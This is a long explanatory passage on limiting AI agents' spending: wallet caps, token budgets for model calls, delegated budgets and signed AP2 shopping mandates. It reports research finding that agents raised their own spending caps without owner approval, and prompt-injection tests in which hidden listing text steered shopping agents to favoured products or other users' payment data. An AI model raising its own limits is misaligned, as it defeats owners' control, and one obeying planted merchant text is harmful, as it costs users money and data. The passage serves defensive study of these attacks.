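A cap is useful only if the agent can't raise it. In *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that agents often raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval. The researchers reported the problem to Circle on 22 September 2026. Circle has since added a warning to its documentation, advising owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account and to enter Circle's one-time codes themselves.

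Breckenridge and colleagues call the warning sensible but point out that it relies on the owner to act on it. They recommend that the wallet service require approval through a trusted device outside the agent's control. Until then, owners of Coinbase's wallet would do well to follow Circle's advice, since they also control their wallet through an email address and a one-time code.

In AESP, the owner must sign every policy change from their own device. Raising a budget also requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding a permitted recipient needs only an ordinary confirmation. For the office, adding a recipient could be the more dangerous change. A look-alike seller whose address isn't on the list can't be paid even if the cap is raised, but once the owner adds that address, the seller can steal $38 under the existing cap.

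Fireblocks recommends that companies require two approvers for any change to the rules, which protects against one careless or dishonest employee as well as against the agent. Cobo, another wallet company, is stricter. According to its *Spend limits*, the limits in a permission are fixed once the permission becomes active, so neither the agent nor an owner in a hurry can raise them. An owner who later needs a larger limit has to grant a new permission, so granting new permissions needs as much protection as changing old ones.

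Cloudflare plans to let agents that reach their limit ask for more money, which weakens the cap if the owner approves out of habit. An attacker can create that habit by triggering many requests. AESP gives the example of 50 review requests within 30 minutes and acknowledges that it does not limit how fast they arrive.

Owners also need a quick way to reduce an agent's powers. AESP has an emergency freeze that stops the engine from signing anything more for that agent. The freeze can't recall payments already signed or allowances the agent has already granted. To edit a list of permitted addresses in Circle's wallet, an owner has to reset the rules for the relevant blockchain and enter them again. The wallet has fewer restrictions between the two steps, so the owner should stop the agent first.

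### The five test payments against a Circle wallet

Suppose the office gives its agent a Circle wallet with caps of $50 per payment, $50 per day, $100 per week and $200 per month. In the second column, the office also allows payments only to the supplier's address. In the third, it keeps these rules and puts only $40 in the wallet. The agent pays by ordinary USDC transfer, so Circle's recipient rules apply.

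| Test payment | Caps only | Caps and a permitted recipient | The same rules with a $40 balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop, all on one day | Only the first passes | Only the first passes | Only the first passes |
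| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Passes | Passes | Passes if the money is still there |
| Most that the agent can spend | $200 per month | $200 per month | $40 until the next top-up |

The daily cap stops the retry loop at its second payment, as a daily limit per merchant would on a card. It is less effective against a slow loop. A program that retried once a day would pay on the first two days, be blocked by the weekly cap on the third, and resume a week after the first payment. All five payments would go through in about two weeks.

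The daily and weekly caps also slow down a thief. With only the per-payment and monthly caps, someone who controlled the agent could take $200 in a few minutes. With all four caps, the thief could take $50 at once and $50 a day later, then would have to wait until the first payment left the seven-day window. Stealing the full $200 would take at least eight days, long enough for the office to notice if somebody checks the account every week.

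Circle's limits and address rules have no expiry date, so the late payment goes through. The office could remove the supplier's address on Friday evening, but someone would have to remember to do it. If the wallet holds money for only one order, the office can instead withdraw the remaining money after the deadline.

The gift card passes in every column because Circle's rules use only amounts and addresses. Paying through x402 wouldn't change this. A price demand can describe what the seller is charging for, but the seller writes that description, and a wallet would need a different kind of rule to compare it with the office's order.

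## Budgets for model calls and sub-agents

An agent usually spends money before it buys anything, because it calls a language model over the internet and the model's provider charges the developer for every call. The agent may also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and these make calls too. To find one $38 box of paper, the office's agent might read twenty product pages and ask three sub-agents to compare suppliers. A wallet's caps don't cover these calls if the provider charges the developer's account directly.

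Providers price model calls by the text token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They charge for both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

### A catalogue of budget overruns

*Token Budgets*, the source of the budget value that a program can't duplicate, also catalogues 63 incidents of uncontrolled spending on model calls. They come from 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, including LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, where developers share code and report problems. Searches for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" found 167 candidate reports. The paper kept 110 that stated a loss, described a specific cause or included an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers.

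Of these 110 reports, 63 are confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. A further 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline.

| Main cause | Reports | Projects or frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 | 9 |
| Conversations or prompts that kept growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplied the cost | 13 | 5 |
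| No working budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Work handed to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that never reached the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that multiplied the cost | 6 | 2 |

The table covers all 110 reports, so it doesn't show how many of the 63 overruns had each cause. The categories also overlap. When a second person sorted the reports by cause, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on simpler labels such as "unfixed bug" and "feature request".

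Not every report states a loss. The largest stated loss, about $2,150 for a single user, makes up most of the catalogue's total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because a loop kept compressing the conversation history. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats another source's account of a much larger bill, $47,000, after two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days.

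The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because it selected projects and reports that mentioned them. It also leaves out closed-source products and incidents that companies kept private. As a check, the same study examined 20 popular agent projects without first searching for budget problems, and found likely cases in 12 of them. One person classified those cases, often from just the title and first comment. The problem clearly recurs across projects, but neither sample measures what share of users it affects.

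The catalogue contains no cases where a fix prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. This is partly because the catalogue relies on reports, and people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

### How spending gets past a budget

A retry loop often starts with a small error. A tool fails, the agent adds the error message to the conversation, and the model suggests the same call again. Each new request usually includes the whole conversation so far, so later attempts cost more. If the first call costs a and every failure adds b to the price of the next one, then n calls cost

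n × a + b × n × (n − 1) / 2.

With a at two cents and b at one cent, ten calls cost 65 cents and a hundred cost $51.50.

Many frameworks limit the number of steps an agent may take, but the price of a step varies. *Token Budgets* tested this on a retry loop with a cap of $0.0054. Systems that relied on step limits spent as much as 1,395% of the cap.

A dollar limit has a different weakness. The developer doesn't know the price of a call until the model has finished its answer. Suppose a program has spent $0.99 of a $1.00 budget. It checks that some money remains and makes a call that costs 30 cents, bringing the total to $1.29. Ye and Tan report a similar case, in which an agent with a budget of 40,000 text tokens had used 56,000 by the time their monitor halted it.

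To prevent this, the program can reserve money before the call, as AESP does before a payment. Because the price isn't known yet, the program reserves an estimate of the highest possible price and later returns the unused part. It bases the estimate on the length of the request and a maximum answer length, which the provider enforces. The default method in *Token Budgets* typically reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more exact method came close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call.

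Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they produce hidden working text before they answer. This text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the usual limit on answer length may not cover it. The developer should first use the provider's own limit on reasoning.

Parallel calls cause the same race as simultaneous wallet payments, and the wait for a model's reply leaves plenty of time between the check and the update. In one experiment, three sub-agents shared a budget of $0.0006, and each made a call costing $0.00023. In all 30 trials, all three checked the budget before any recorded its spending, so the total reached $0.00069. With a lock, which lets only one sub-agent check and reserve at a time, no trial exceeded the budget. The settings made the model's output nearly identical each time, so the trials demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it occurs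 in practice.

People also mistake alerts for limits. At the Claude Code user's average of $59 a day, an agent spends another $177 if nobody reads the alert for three days. Some tools stop the agent, but they count the cost of a call only after it finishes, so the agent can still make one call too many. Developers should check whether a "budget" setting blocks calls or only sends a message.

Even a strict counter can be wrong if the provider underreports usage. In a simulation in *Token Budgets*, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget when the provider reported half the true cost. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by 138% on average. Comparing the counter with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%, though most sessions still went over. A hard limit at the provider is therefore a useful second barrier, but it usually applies to a whole account,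 so it can't divide the money among individual agents.

### A budget that a program can use only once

If a program stores a budget as an ordinary number, it can copy $1.00 into three variables and let three sub-agents spend $1.00 each. *Token Budgets* prevents such copies with an affine type, whose values a program may use at most once. Its implementation is in Rust, a language whose compiler already applies this rule to other data.

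Suppose a program holds a $1.00 budget and must give a sub-agent $0.40. It calls `split`, which takes the original budget and returns two new ones, worth $0.60 and $0.40. The program keeps the $0.60 and passes on the $0.40. If a later line uses the original $1.00 budget, the program will not compile. Another function, `spend`, takes a budget, subtracts the reserved cost of a call and returns the remainder. The program may also discard a budget without spending it, which can only lower the total.

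The compiler rejected all nine test programs written to break these rules. In 160 runs with real models and varying amounts of randomness, no run exceeded its cap. But for a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well with the same cost estimates. The type has an advantage when several sub-agents work at once, because code that omits the lock doesn't compile.

Splitting a budget can also block affordable work. When the program divided the $0.0006 budget equally, each sub-agent received $0.0002, but each call needed a reservation of $0.00031, so the program refused all three. The shared counter with a lock allowed one call on the same budget. With a budget of $0.001, all three sub-agents could make their calls.

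In a trial with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, cautious cost estimates stopped the agent before it had spent its budget. With a cap of five cents, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents. The program refused the other 18 because the remaining cent or so was less than the next reservation.

Few of the projects in the catalogue could adopt this remedy directly, as most use Python and none uses Rust. It also works only if the code that creates budgets can be trusted, since that code can create another $1.00 at any time. The compiler's guarantee holds only within one running program, so it can't stop a sub-agent on another company's server from overspending.

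### Three valid tokens worth $1.50

The Agent Identity Protocol is designed for delegation between separate systems. As the first section explained, the budget in an *AIP* token is a ceiling and not a running balance. Suppose a principal gives an agent a signed token with a $1.00 budget:

1. The agent adds a signed entry that gives the first sub-agent $0.50. The entry is valid because $0.50 is no more than $1.00.
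2. It starts again from the original token and gives a second sub-agent $0.50. The parent's ceiling is still $1.00, so this entry is valid too.
3. It does the same for a third sub-agent.

Together, the sub-agents can now spend $1.50, even if other software keeps each one within its $0.50 ceiling. The parent's token still permits another $1.00, for a total of $2.50. Each sub-agent could also pass its full $0.50 ceiling to several more agents. AIP limits the length of a delegation chain (three delegations by default) but not the number of agents at each level.

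This design lets a server verify a token from its signatures and rules in under a millisecond, without asking the parent. But a server that contacts nobody can't know what the other sub-agents have spent. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in its tests, including attempts to use powers that the parent hadn't granted, but none of the six types of attack combined the spending of several valid tokens. After a task, an agent can add a signed record of what it spent, but the record is optional, and by default nobody else checks the figure.

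### Subtracting each grant from the parent

Ye and Tan's agent contracts require that the budgets given to sub-agents add up to no more than the parent's budget. For grants b₁, b₂ and so on from a budget B:

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B.

If the parent's balance falls with each grant, the third sub-agent gets nothing:

| Grant | Parent's ceiling in AIP | Parent's balance with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| First $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
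| Second $0.50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Third $0.50 | $1.00, and the grant is valid | $0, and the system refuses the grant |

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of a budget for unexpected costs and returning unspent money to a common pool. With a $1.00 budget and a 10% reserve, three sub-agents would get $0.30 each. If the first finishes after spending $0.12, the other $0.18 goes back to the pool, which then has $0.28 for any sub-agent that needs more. *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend their own abilities, works similarly. A parent agent lends its sub-agent a usage budget called fuel. The system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel, and the loan returns when the sub-agent retires.

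Some systems instead apply one shared limit to an agent and all its sub-agents. *FactGate* (2026) uses a single record to limit how much data a task and all its sub-tasks can see, so creating more workers doesn't increase the limit. A shared counter for money, like the one in the first section, would also avoid leaving unspent money with agents that had finished. But one sub-agent could spend the whole budget, and each would need to reach the counter before spending. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires that cost ceilings never rise as work passes down a chain. That rule alone would allow all three $0.50 grants, so the software that tracks spending also has to add up the amounts across the branches.

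Subtraction can still fail when a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example that works as follows with a $1.00 budget:

1. The parent gives workers A and B $0.50 each, and B spends its share.
2. A sends a $0.50 payment, but the reply never arrives.
3. The controlling program assumes that A has failed and returns A's $0.50 to the parent.
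4. B receives and spends that $0.50. A's original payment then goes through, for a total of $1.50.

Every grant was within the parent's balance, but the controller took the lack of a response as proof that no payment had happened. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the $0.50 reserved until there is reliable evidence that the payment succeeded or failed. If none arrives, the money stays unavailable permanently. Spending stayed within the budget in their simulations of crashes, repeated messages and late payments, but they didn't test the scheme in a live service.

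### Low cost and useful work

Budgets are good at stopping runaway costs. Ye and Tan had agents solve 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The contract allowed 50,000 text tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents received updates on their usage. Without the contract, they could take six rounds and had no token limit. With it, average use fell from 34,606 text tokens to 3,461, and the most expensive runs disappeared. The average contracted run used only 7% of its token limit, so the limit on rounds and the updates probably saved more than the token limit did.

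The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%. That drop could be chance, but it could also be a real decline that a test of 70 problems is too small to confirm. In another test, agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles without extended reasoning and 86% with a moderate amount. A tighter budget can therefore save money but make the work worse.

A spending counter can't detect poor work, because it records the same $0.30 for a good comparison of paper suppliers as for a bad one. Ye and Tan's contracts therefore list success criteria, such as a program passing its tests, separately from resource limits. An agent can stay within budget and still fail these criteria. Somebody has to write suitable ones for each task.

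A purchase can also cause harm that its price doesn't reflect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent allowed to spend $20 on a computing service with read-only access. The payment is correct, but the provider returns a login with administrator powers. Another agent signs up four free workers when its principal allows only one, and a budget can't stop it because the price is zero. A refund may not undo the harm, because the agent may keep a login that came with the purchase.

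### The five test payments with a delegated budget

Suppose the office's main agent gives a buying sub-agent $40 to spend on printer paper by Friday. In the first column, the $40 is a signed ceiling like AIP's, and software compares each payment with it but keeps no total. In the second column, software subtracts the $40 from the main agent's balance and checks the sub-agent's remaining money before each payment.

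| Test payment | Ceiling in a signed token | Amount subtracted from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Passes | Passes |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | All five pass | Only the first passes |
| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Fails | Fails |
| Most that the sub-agent can spend | No total limit before Friday | $40 |

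If a confirmation is lost during the retry loop, the software may assume that the payment failed and return the $38 to the budget. The sub-agent can then pay again, and all five payments go through. If the software instead keeps the $38 reserved, as Zhu and Wang recommend, the second payment fails.

The payment to the look-alike seller is allowed because neither budget specifies a payee. A success criterion such as "the approved supplier has confirmed an order for one box of paper" would catch both this payment and the gift card. But if the software checks the criterion only when the sub-agent reports back, it will catch them after the office has already paid.

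## Signed shopping mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The office in the previous section could only check what its sub-agent had bought after paying. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, describes the goods in a signed document that the shop checks before it completes the sale. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops online sign-in standards.

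The first version used three documents, called the intent, cart and payment mandates. The current version, 0.2, has two: a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate states the conditions a later purchase must meet, while a closed mandate covers one particular purchase.

### From an open mandate to a payment

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy. In the direct mode, a person sees the finished cart and approves it, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. In the autonomous mode, the person approves open mandates and the agent completes the purchase alone. For the printer paper, the autonomous mode would run as follows:

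1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows them to someone at the office, who approves them. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key.
2. The agent chooses a box of paper. The supplier returns a signed description of the order, with the item, quantity and price.
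3. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. The closed checkout mandate contains a hash of the supplier's order, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. The closed payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card, and contains the same hash.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the wallet or bank that supplies the payment details. If the payment meets every condition, the provider releases a payment credential for this order.
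5. The agent sends that credential and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier confirms that the hash matches its order and that the goods meet the conditions, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

The specification requires ordinary code for all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of its work, so AP2's conditions are typed rules.

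The person at the office doesn't need a signing key, because the specification also accepts a signature from a trusted agent provider, the company behind the agent. That signature proves only that the company vouches for the person's approval, so it would be weak evidence in a dispute between the office and the company over what the office had approved.

### The mandates for the printer paper

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two conditions and its *Payment Mandate* defines eight. Both can also have an expiry time. The table shows what each condition means and how the office might fill it in.

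| Mandate | Condition | What it expresses | The office's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Intent: the seller | The approved supplier |
| Checkout | Line items | Intent: the goods and quantity | One box, by product code |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Intent: who gets the money | The approved supplier |
| Payment | Amount range | Amount | At most $40 per payment |
| Payment | Budget | Amount | At most $40 in total |
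| Payment | Recurrence | Intent: how often | Once |
| Payment | Execution date | Intent: when the money moves | By Friday |
| Payment | Reference | Intent: a link to the goods | This order's open checkout mandate |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | Neither | The office's card |
| Payment | Allowed payment initiation providers | Neither | Not used |
| Both | Expiry | Intent: when the agent may use the mandate | End of Friday |

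Only two of the ten conditions are amounts. The closed payment mandate for the right order would then list the supplier, the amount of $38, the office's card and the hash of the order.

None of the conditions specifies what a purchase is for. If the office needs paper for an inkjet printer, someone has to find a suitable product's code and list it. Developers can define new conditions if they specify the fields and an exact method for evaluating them. Zhu and Wang note that such a condition could also cover what a purchased login or server may be used for, which an ordinary mandate does not specify.

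The two amounts use different units, which can cause mistakes like the decimal errors in token allowances. The amount range uses whole cents, so $40 is 4000. The budget appears to use dollars, with 1000.00 as the example. A program that wrote 4000 in both fields would set a budget of $4,000 instead of $40. Even the documentation's example of an amount range contains 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents.

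The office needs both time limits because a closed payment mandate can schedule a payment for a future date. If the only limit were a Friday expiry, the agent could on Thursday schedule a payment for three weeks later.

### How AP2 matches the goods

The line-items condition compares the product codes in the cart with the codes in the mandate. The cart must contain the required quantity and nothing else, so an order for one box of paper plus a gift card fails. The office can list several acceptable codes for the agent to choose from.

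But the quantity applies to the whole list, so the office can't write "one full box or two half-size packs". If it adds the half-size pack to a list with a quantity of one, the agent may buy only half as much paper as the office needs. The office could sign a separate open mandate for the two packs, but something would have to stop the agent from using both mandates.

The comparison does not include the product's title. Since the agent drafts the mandate, a deceived agent could put the code for a gift card beside the title "printer paper". The trusted surface would catch this only if it looked up the code in the supplier's catalogue.

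The supplier checks the goods against the mandate, although it profits from the sale. AP2 keeps the two mandates separate for privacy, so the credential provider normally sees the payee and the amount but not the items. A dishonest supplier could skip the check and sell a gift card under a mandate for paper, and the office would then have to use the mandate as evidence in a dispute. The payee and amount conditions are more reliable because the credential provider checks them independently of the supplier.

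### The five test payments against AP2 mandates

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. A lost confirmation isn't a rejection, so an agent that follows this rule won't pay again in a retry loop. A faulty agent may pay again anyway, and the credential provider is allowed to reject the repeated mandate but doesn't have to.

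A $40 budget is a better safeguard because the credential provider has to keep a running total to evaluate it, so a second $38 payment fails. A limit of one purchase is less certain to block that payment. The rule compares the limit with the "current occurrences", and it is unclear whether that number includes the payment under review.

In the table's first column, a person approves each finished cart. The second column uses all the office's settings above. The third omits the list of goods, as AP2 permits, and keeps the other settings.

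| Test payment | Direct mode | Open mandate with the goods listed | Open mandate without the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Fails if the person notices | Fails if the supplier applies the rule | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Fails if the person notices | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | Each new order needs approval | Only the first passes | Only the first passes |
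| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Needs a new approval | Fails | Fails |
| Most that the agent can spend | Whatever the person approves | $40 | $40 |

AP2 has a ready-made field that can stop the gift card without a person looking at the order, which none of the cards, allowances or wallets in the earlier sections had. The office gets that protection only if it knows the product code in advance. (For a stablecoin payment, the wallet also has to produce a signature that keeps to the mandate, which the next section examines.)

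A seller might avoid all these checks by not supporting AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* covers the use of AP2 within the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for shopping software. Mandates apply there only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them, so the look-alike seller could offer an ordinary checkout instead. The office is safe from this if its credential provider never releases payment details without a mandate, but not if the agent also holds a normal card number.

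### TIVA and Verifiable Intent

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes TIVA (Trustless Intent Verification for Autonomous Agents), which moves the check onto a blockchain. A wallet contract holds the user's money and accepts two kinds of permission. With a pre-signed mandate, the user approves one task, such as buying up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named vendor before a certain date. The agent attaches the mandate to its payment request, and the contract rejects anything outside the terms. With an on-chain policy, the user sets standing rules, such as up to 10 USDC a day for cloud services and manual approval above that.

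Unlike AP2, TIVA doesn't rely on the seller to apply the rules, but its contract can check only the vendor's address and the amount against the mandate. Someone else has to supply the item and quantity, and if that is the agent, a deceived agent can describe a gift card as paper. A rule about "cloud services" has the same problem, because someone has to decide which addresses sell them. Acharya offers a qualitative security analysis and concedes that an agent can still misbehave within its permitted scope.

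TIVA can also keep the user's limit secret with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a price is within the limit without revealing the limit. This matters because a supplier that knew the office would pay $40 might charge $40. AP2 uses a simpler method, putting the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider and the payment processor but not to the shop. A shop that processes its own payments may still learn the limit and use it to price the next order.

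*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) says that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces proof of what the customer authorised, for use in later disputes, but doesn't prevent a payment. AP2's mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence, though the specification leaves the dispute procedure to others. Like the approval records in ChatGPT Wallet, such proof can help either side. It would help the supplier if the agent had made a poor choice that the customer's permission allowed.

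### Steering the agent before it signs

A signature protects the order from later changes, but it doesn't show how the agent made its choice. Debi, Zhu and Gupta published the first prompt-injection tests of AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). They built a shopping system of four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to find outdoor basketball shoes.

In ten ordinary runs, the system ranked suitable shoes first. In another ten, one product's description contained hidden instructions to favour that product, and the system ranked it first every time. Six of those ten rankings clearly contradicted the user's preferences, for example on brand. In a third set of ten, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data. The system exposed it in two runs and made partial attempts in three more.

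Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true data exposure rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The ranking test measured which product came first, not what anyone bought. A person still had to approve the cart in this setup and might have noticed the wrong brand.

Louck and colleagues tested whether the text of a merchant's listings could affect the signed purchase itself. Their tests assume an honest user and an attacking merchant who controls only that text. The main results are for Gemini Flash-Lite, the line of small models that AP2's sample agents use by default.

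| Effect on the agent | Success rate | Response of the proposed defence, A-VIP |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up another user's payment methods | 90% | Blocks the lookup |
| It fills a cart with something other than what the user was shown | 56% | Blocks the cart |
| It picks a more expensive product from those displayed | 73.3% | Asks the user about spending that the intent didn't authorise |

The first attack reveals labels such as the card type and last four digits, not the full card number. Like the second, it relies on planted instructions, which a model can learn to ignore.

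In the third attack, the merchant makes a factual claim, for example about stock or how one product relates to another, instead of giving an instruction. The agent takes the claim into account, as it should if the claim is true. An office would want to know that the cheaper box is out of stock, so a filter can't simply remove such statements from listings. The resulting cart matches the listing exactly, and every signature is valid.

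This attack worked on all seventeen Google models tested, on three unrelated agent frameworks and on Google's consumer assistant. Against one of two models from other companies, the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time, so training can apparently make a model resistant. Neither price nor general ability predicted which models resisted, and a buyer has no easy way to tell which ones do.

These rates measure how well deliberate attacks work on test systems, not how often merchants try them, and they don't come from a working AP2 service with real customers. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2 and instead built a testbed, with five demonstrations covering eight high-risk threats. According to Aviv, version 0.2 fixes some of the problems that earlier researchers found in version 0.1, but the signatures still don't protect the messages and listings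 that shape a purchase before approval.

### How A-VIP ties the purchase to the signed intent

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It treats the signed intent as a capability, in the sense used in the first section, and limits the agent to what that capability grants. It relies mainly on checks that don't involve judging whether a merchant's text is honest.

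The first check concerns the lookup of payment methods. In the AP2 setup that the paper describes, the agent looks up a user's payment methods by email address, so a deceived agent can supply someone else's address. No mandate can prevent this because the lookup happens before a cart exists. A-VIP keeps the user's identifier away from the agent and ties the lookup to the session that requested it. The agent can't name another account, and it gets a token that works once, for one payment company and one cart.

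The second check compares every line of the cart with the listing the user saw. It uses simple arithmetic and product identities, so a changed price or an added item fails. Neither check needs another call to a language model, which would add cost and delay to every payment. In the published tests, the two checks blocked the first two attacks with no false positives.

The third check can only prompt the user for confirmation, which A-VIP does when the agent proposes spending that the signed intent didn't authorise. This also interrupts some honest purchases when the user hasn't set a budget. Setting a budget removes those interruptions, but presumably also removes the warning when a merchant steers the agent to a different choice within the budget, such as a $38 box instead of a $31 one when the budget is $40.

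A-VIP would probably also allow the gift card. If the supplier lists it honestly as a $38 gift card, the cart matches the listing and the amount is within budget. AP2's line-items condition is stronger here because it compares the cart with what the office wanted, while A-VIP compares it with what the merchant displayed. The two would work well together, since the line-items condition doesn't protect the lookup of payment methods.

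### An exact cart or "paper under $40"

An open mandate for one product code from one supplier leaves the agent almost no discretion. A merchant's text can talk the agent out of the purchase but can't get it to buy something else. The drawback, as with a single-use card, is that legitimate orders fail more often, for instance because of a delivery fee or a new product code.

Direct mode also produces an exact cart, but only after the agent has made its choice. The person may approve the $38 box without learning that the agent rejected a $31 one. They are therefore more likely to catch a wrong item than an unnecessarily expensive one.

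At the other extreme, the office might want to approve "paper under $40". AP2's defined conditions can't express this, because they identify goods only by code. The office can either list every acceptable box it knows of or omit the goods and rely on the payee and the amount. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example with the same problem, in which a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The price limit is easy to specify, but the seats may have no codes yet, and "near the main stage" requires judgement.

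A list of acceptable goods limits what steering can cost. Let c be the amount limit and p the lowest total price among the listed products on offer. Then

overpayment ≤ c − p.

If the cheapest acceptable box costs $31, the office can overpay by at most $9 under a $40 limit. A $60 limit would prevent most failures from delivery fees and price rises, but the office could then overpay by up to $29. Without a list of goods, the office could lose the whole $40 even under the lower limit, because the agent might buy something useless. For routine supplies, a sensible compromise is therefore a fairly tight limit with a list of several acceptable products, which also gives the agent another option when one is out of stock.

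AP2 lets the merchant bring the user back to confirm a purchase when the request is less specific, for instance when it names no particular product. This can resolve uncertainty about what the user wants, but it offers little protection against a merchant that planted the misleading text, since that merchant has no reason to ask for confirmation.

AP2 states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model as a potential attacker. It argues that the mandate's conditions strictly limit the worst financial and logical consequences, even when the agent chooses badly.

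Debi and colleagues object that AP2 secures the execution of a decision but not the reasoning behind it. They recommend filtering out injected instructions and using independent checks outside the model for sensitive actions. Louck and colleagues add that conditions limit the damage only if someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for direct mode creates both mandates without conditions, and the accompanying software treats an empty list of conditions as satisfied. The sample agent for autonomous mode does set permitted payees and an amount range.

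In direct mode, the person's approval is supposed to replace the conditions, so the empty mandates are less alarming than they sound. But a developer who reused that sample without the approval step would leave the agent with no limits at all. The objection about reasoning is harder to answer. A complete mandate does cap the loss, as the designers say, and that may be enough for a $40 order. But the signed purchase still isn't good evidence of what the office wanted. If the agent bought the $38 box because of a false claim about the $31 one, the mandate would still prove that the office had authorised the purchase.

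## An experiment comparing displayed limits with what a signature permits

An AP2 mandate specifies a supplier and an amount in dollars. If the office pays in USDC, its wallet must also sign something that a token contract can execute, such as a permit or a payment. The contract doesn't receive the mandate and enforces only what the wallet signed. A signature can therefore allow more than the office approved, even when every field on the wallet's screen is correct.

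In a preprint of 18 November 2026, You and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame measured how often the usual checks miss this. They generated 2,130 signed objects, meaning permits, payments, delegations and other things a wallet can sign. They attacked each object in a local test environment and compared the outcomes with the results of several checks.

### Every transfer that a signature makes possible

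The experiment uses the five-term mandate from the first section. For payees Y, a cumulative cap B and a window from t₀ to t₁, transfers of v₁, v₂ and so on satisfy it if they use the right chain and asset and

each recipient ∈ Y, each time is between t₀ and t₁, and v₁ + v₂ + … ≤ B.

For the printer paper, the mandate might specify USDC on Ethereum, the supplier's address, a total limit of $40, and a window from now until Friday. One payment of $38 or two of $19 would satisfy it, but two of $38 would not.

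The authority closure of a signed object is the set of all series of transfers out of the signer's account that someone holding the object could cause without another signature. The object respects the mandate only if the mandate allows every series in that set, including those that no one is likely to carry out.

The test assumes that everyone who handles the signature may be hostile, including the agent, the shop and the service that submits the payment. They choose when and how often to submit the object, as well as the recipient and the amount if the contract lets them. The test also assumes that the wallet's checker can be trusted and that the contracts behave as their code specifies.

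You and colleagues prove that an object can respect a mandate with named payees, a finite cap and an expiry date only if it meets three conditions:

- It fixes the recipients, through signed fields or through contract code that the wallet trusts.
- It bounds the total amount over all its uses.
- It can execute only within the mandate's time window.

The proof shows what an attacker could do if any condition failed. If the object didn't fix the recipient, the attacker would use their own address. Without a bound on the total, they could repeat or enlarge transfers until they exceeded the cap, and without a time limit they could pay too early or too late. An object passes if it uses the right chain and asset and its recipients, total and time window all fall within the mandate's.

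| Signed object | Who can receive the money | When the money can move | Can it respect the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 allowance or permit | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the owner revokes the allowance | No |
| Permit2 one-time signature with no enforced recipient | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the deadline | No |
| Ordinary transfer, signed and handed to the agent | The signed recipient | At any later time | No |
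| ERC-3009 payment | The signed recipient | Between two signed times | Yes, if its fields match |
| Delegation with conditions on amount, recipient, method and time | The recipient in the condition | Within the time condition | Yes, if its conditions match |

(An allowance for the Permit2 contract itself is an exception, because Permit2 moves no tokens without a further signature.)

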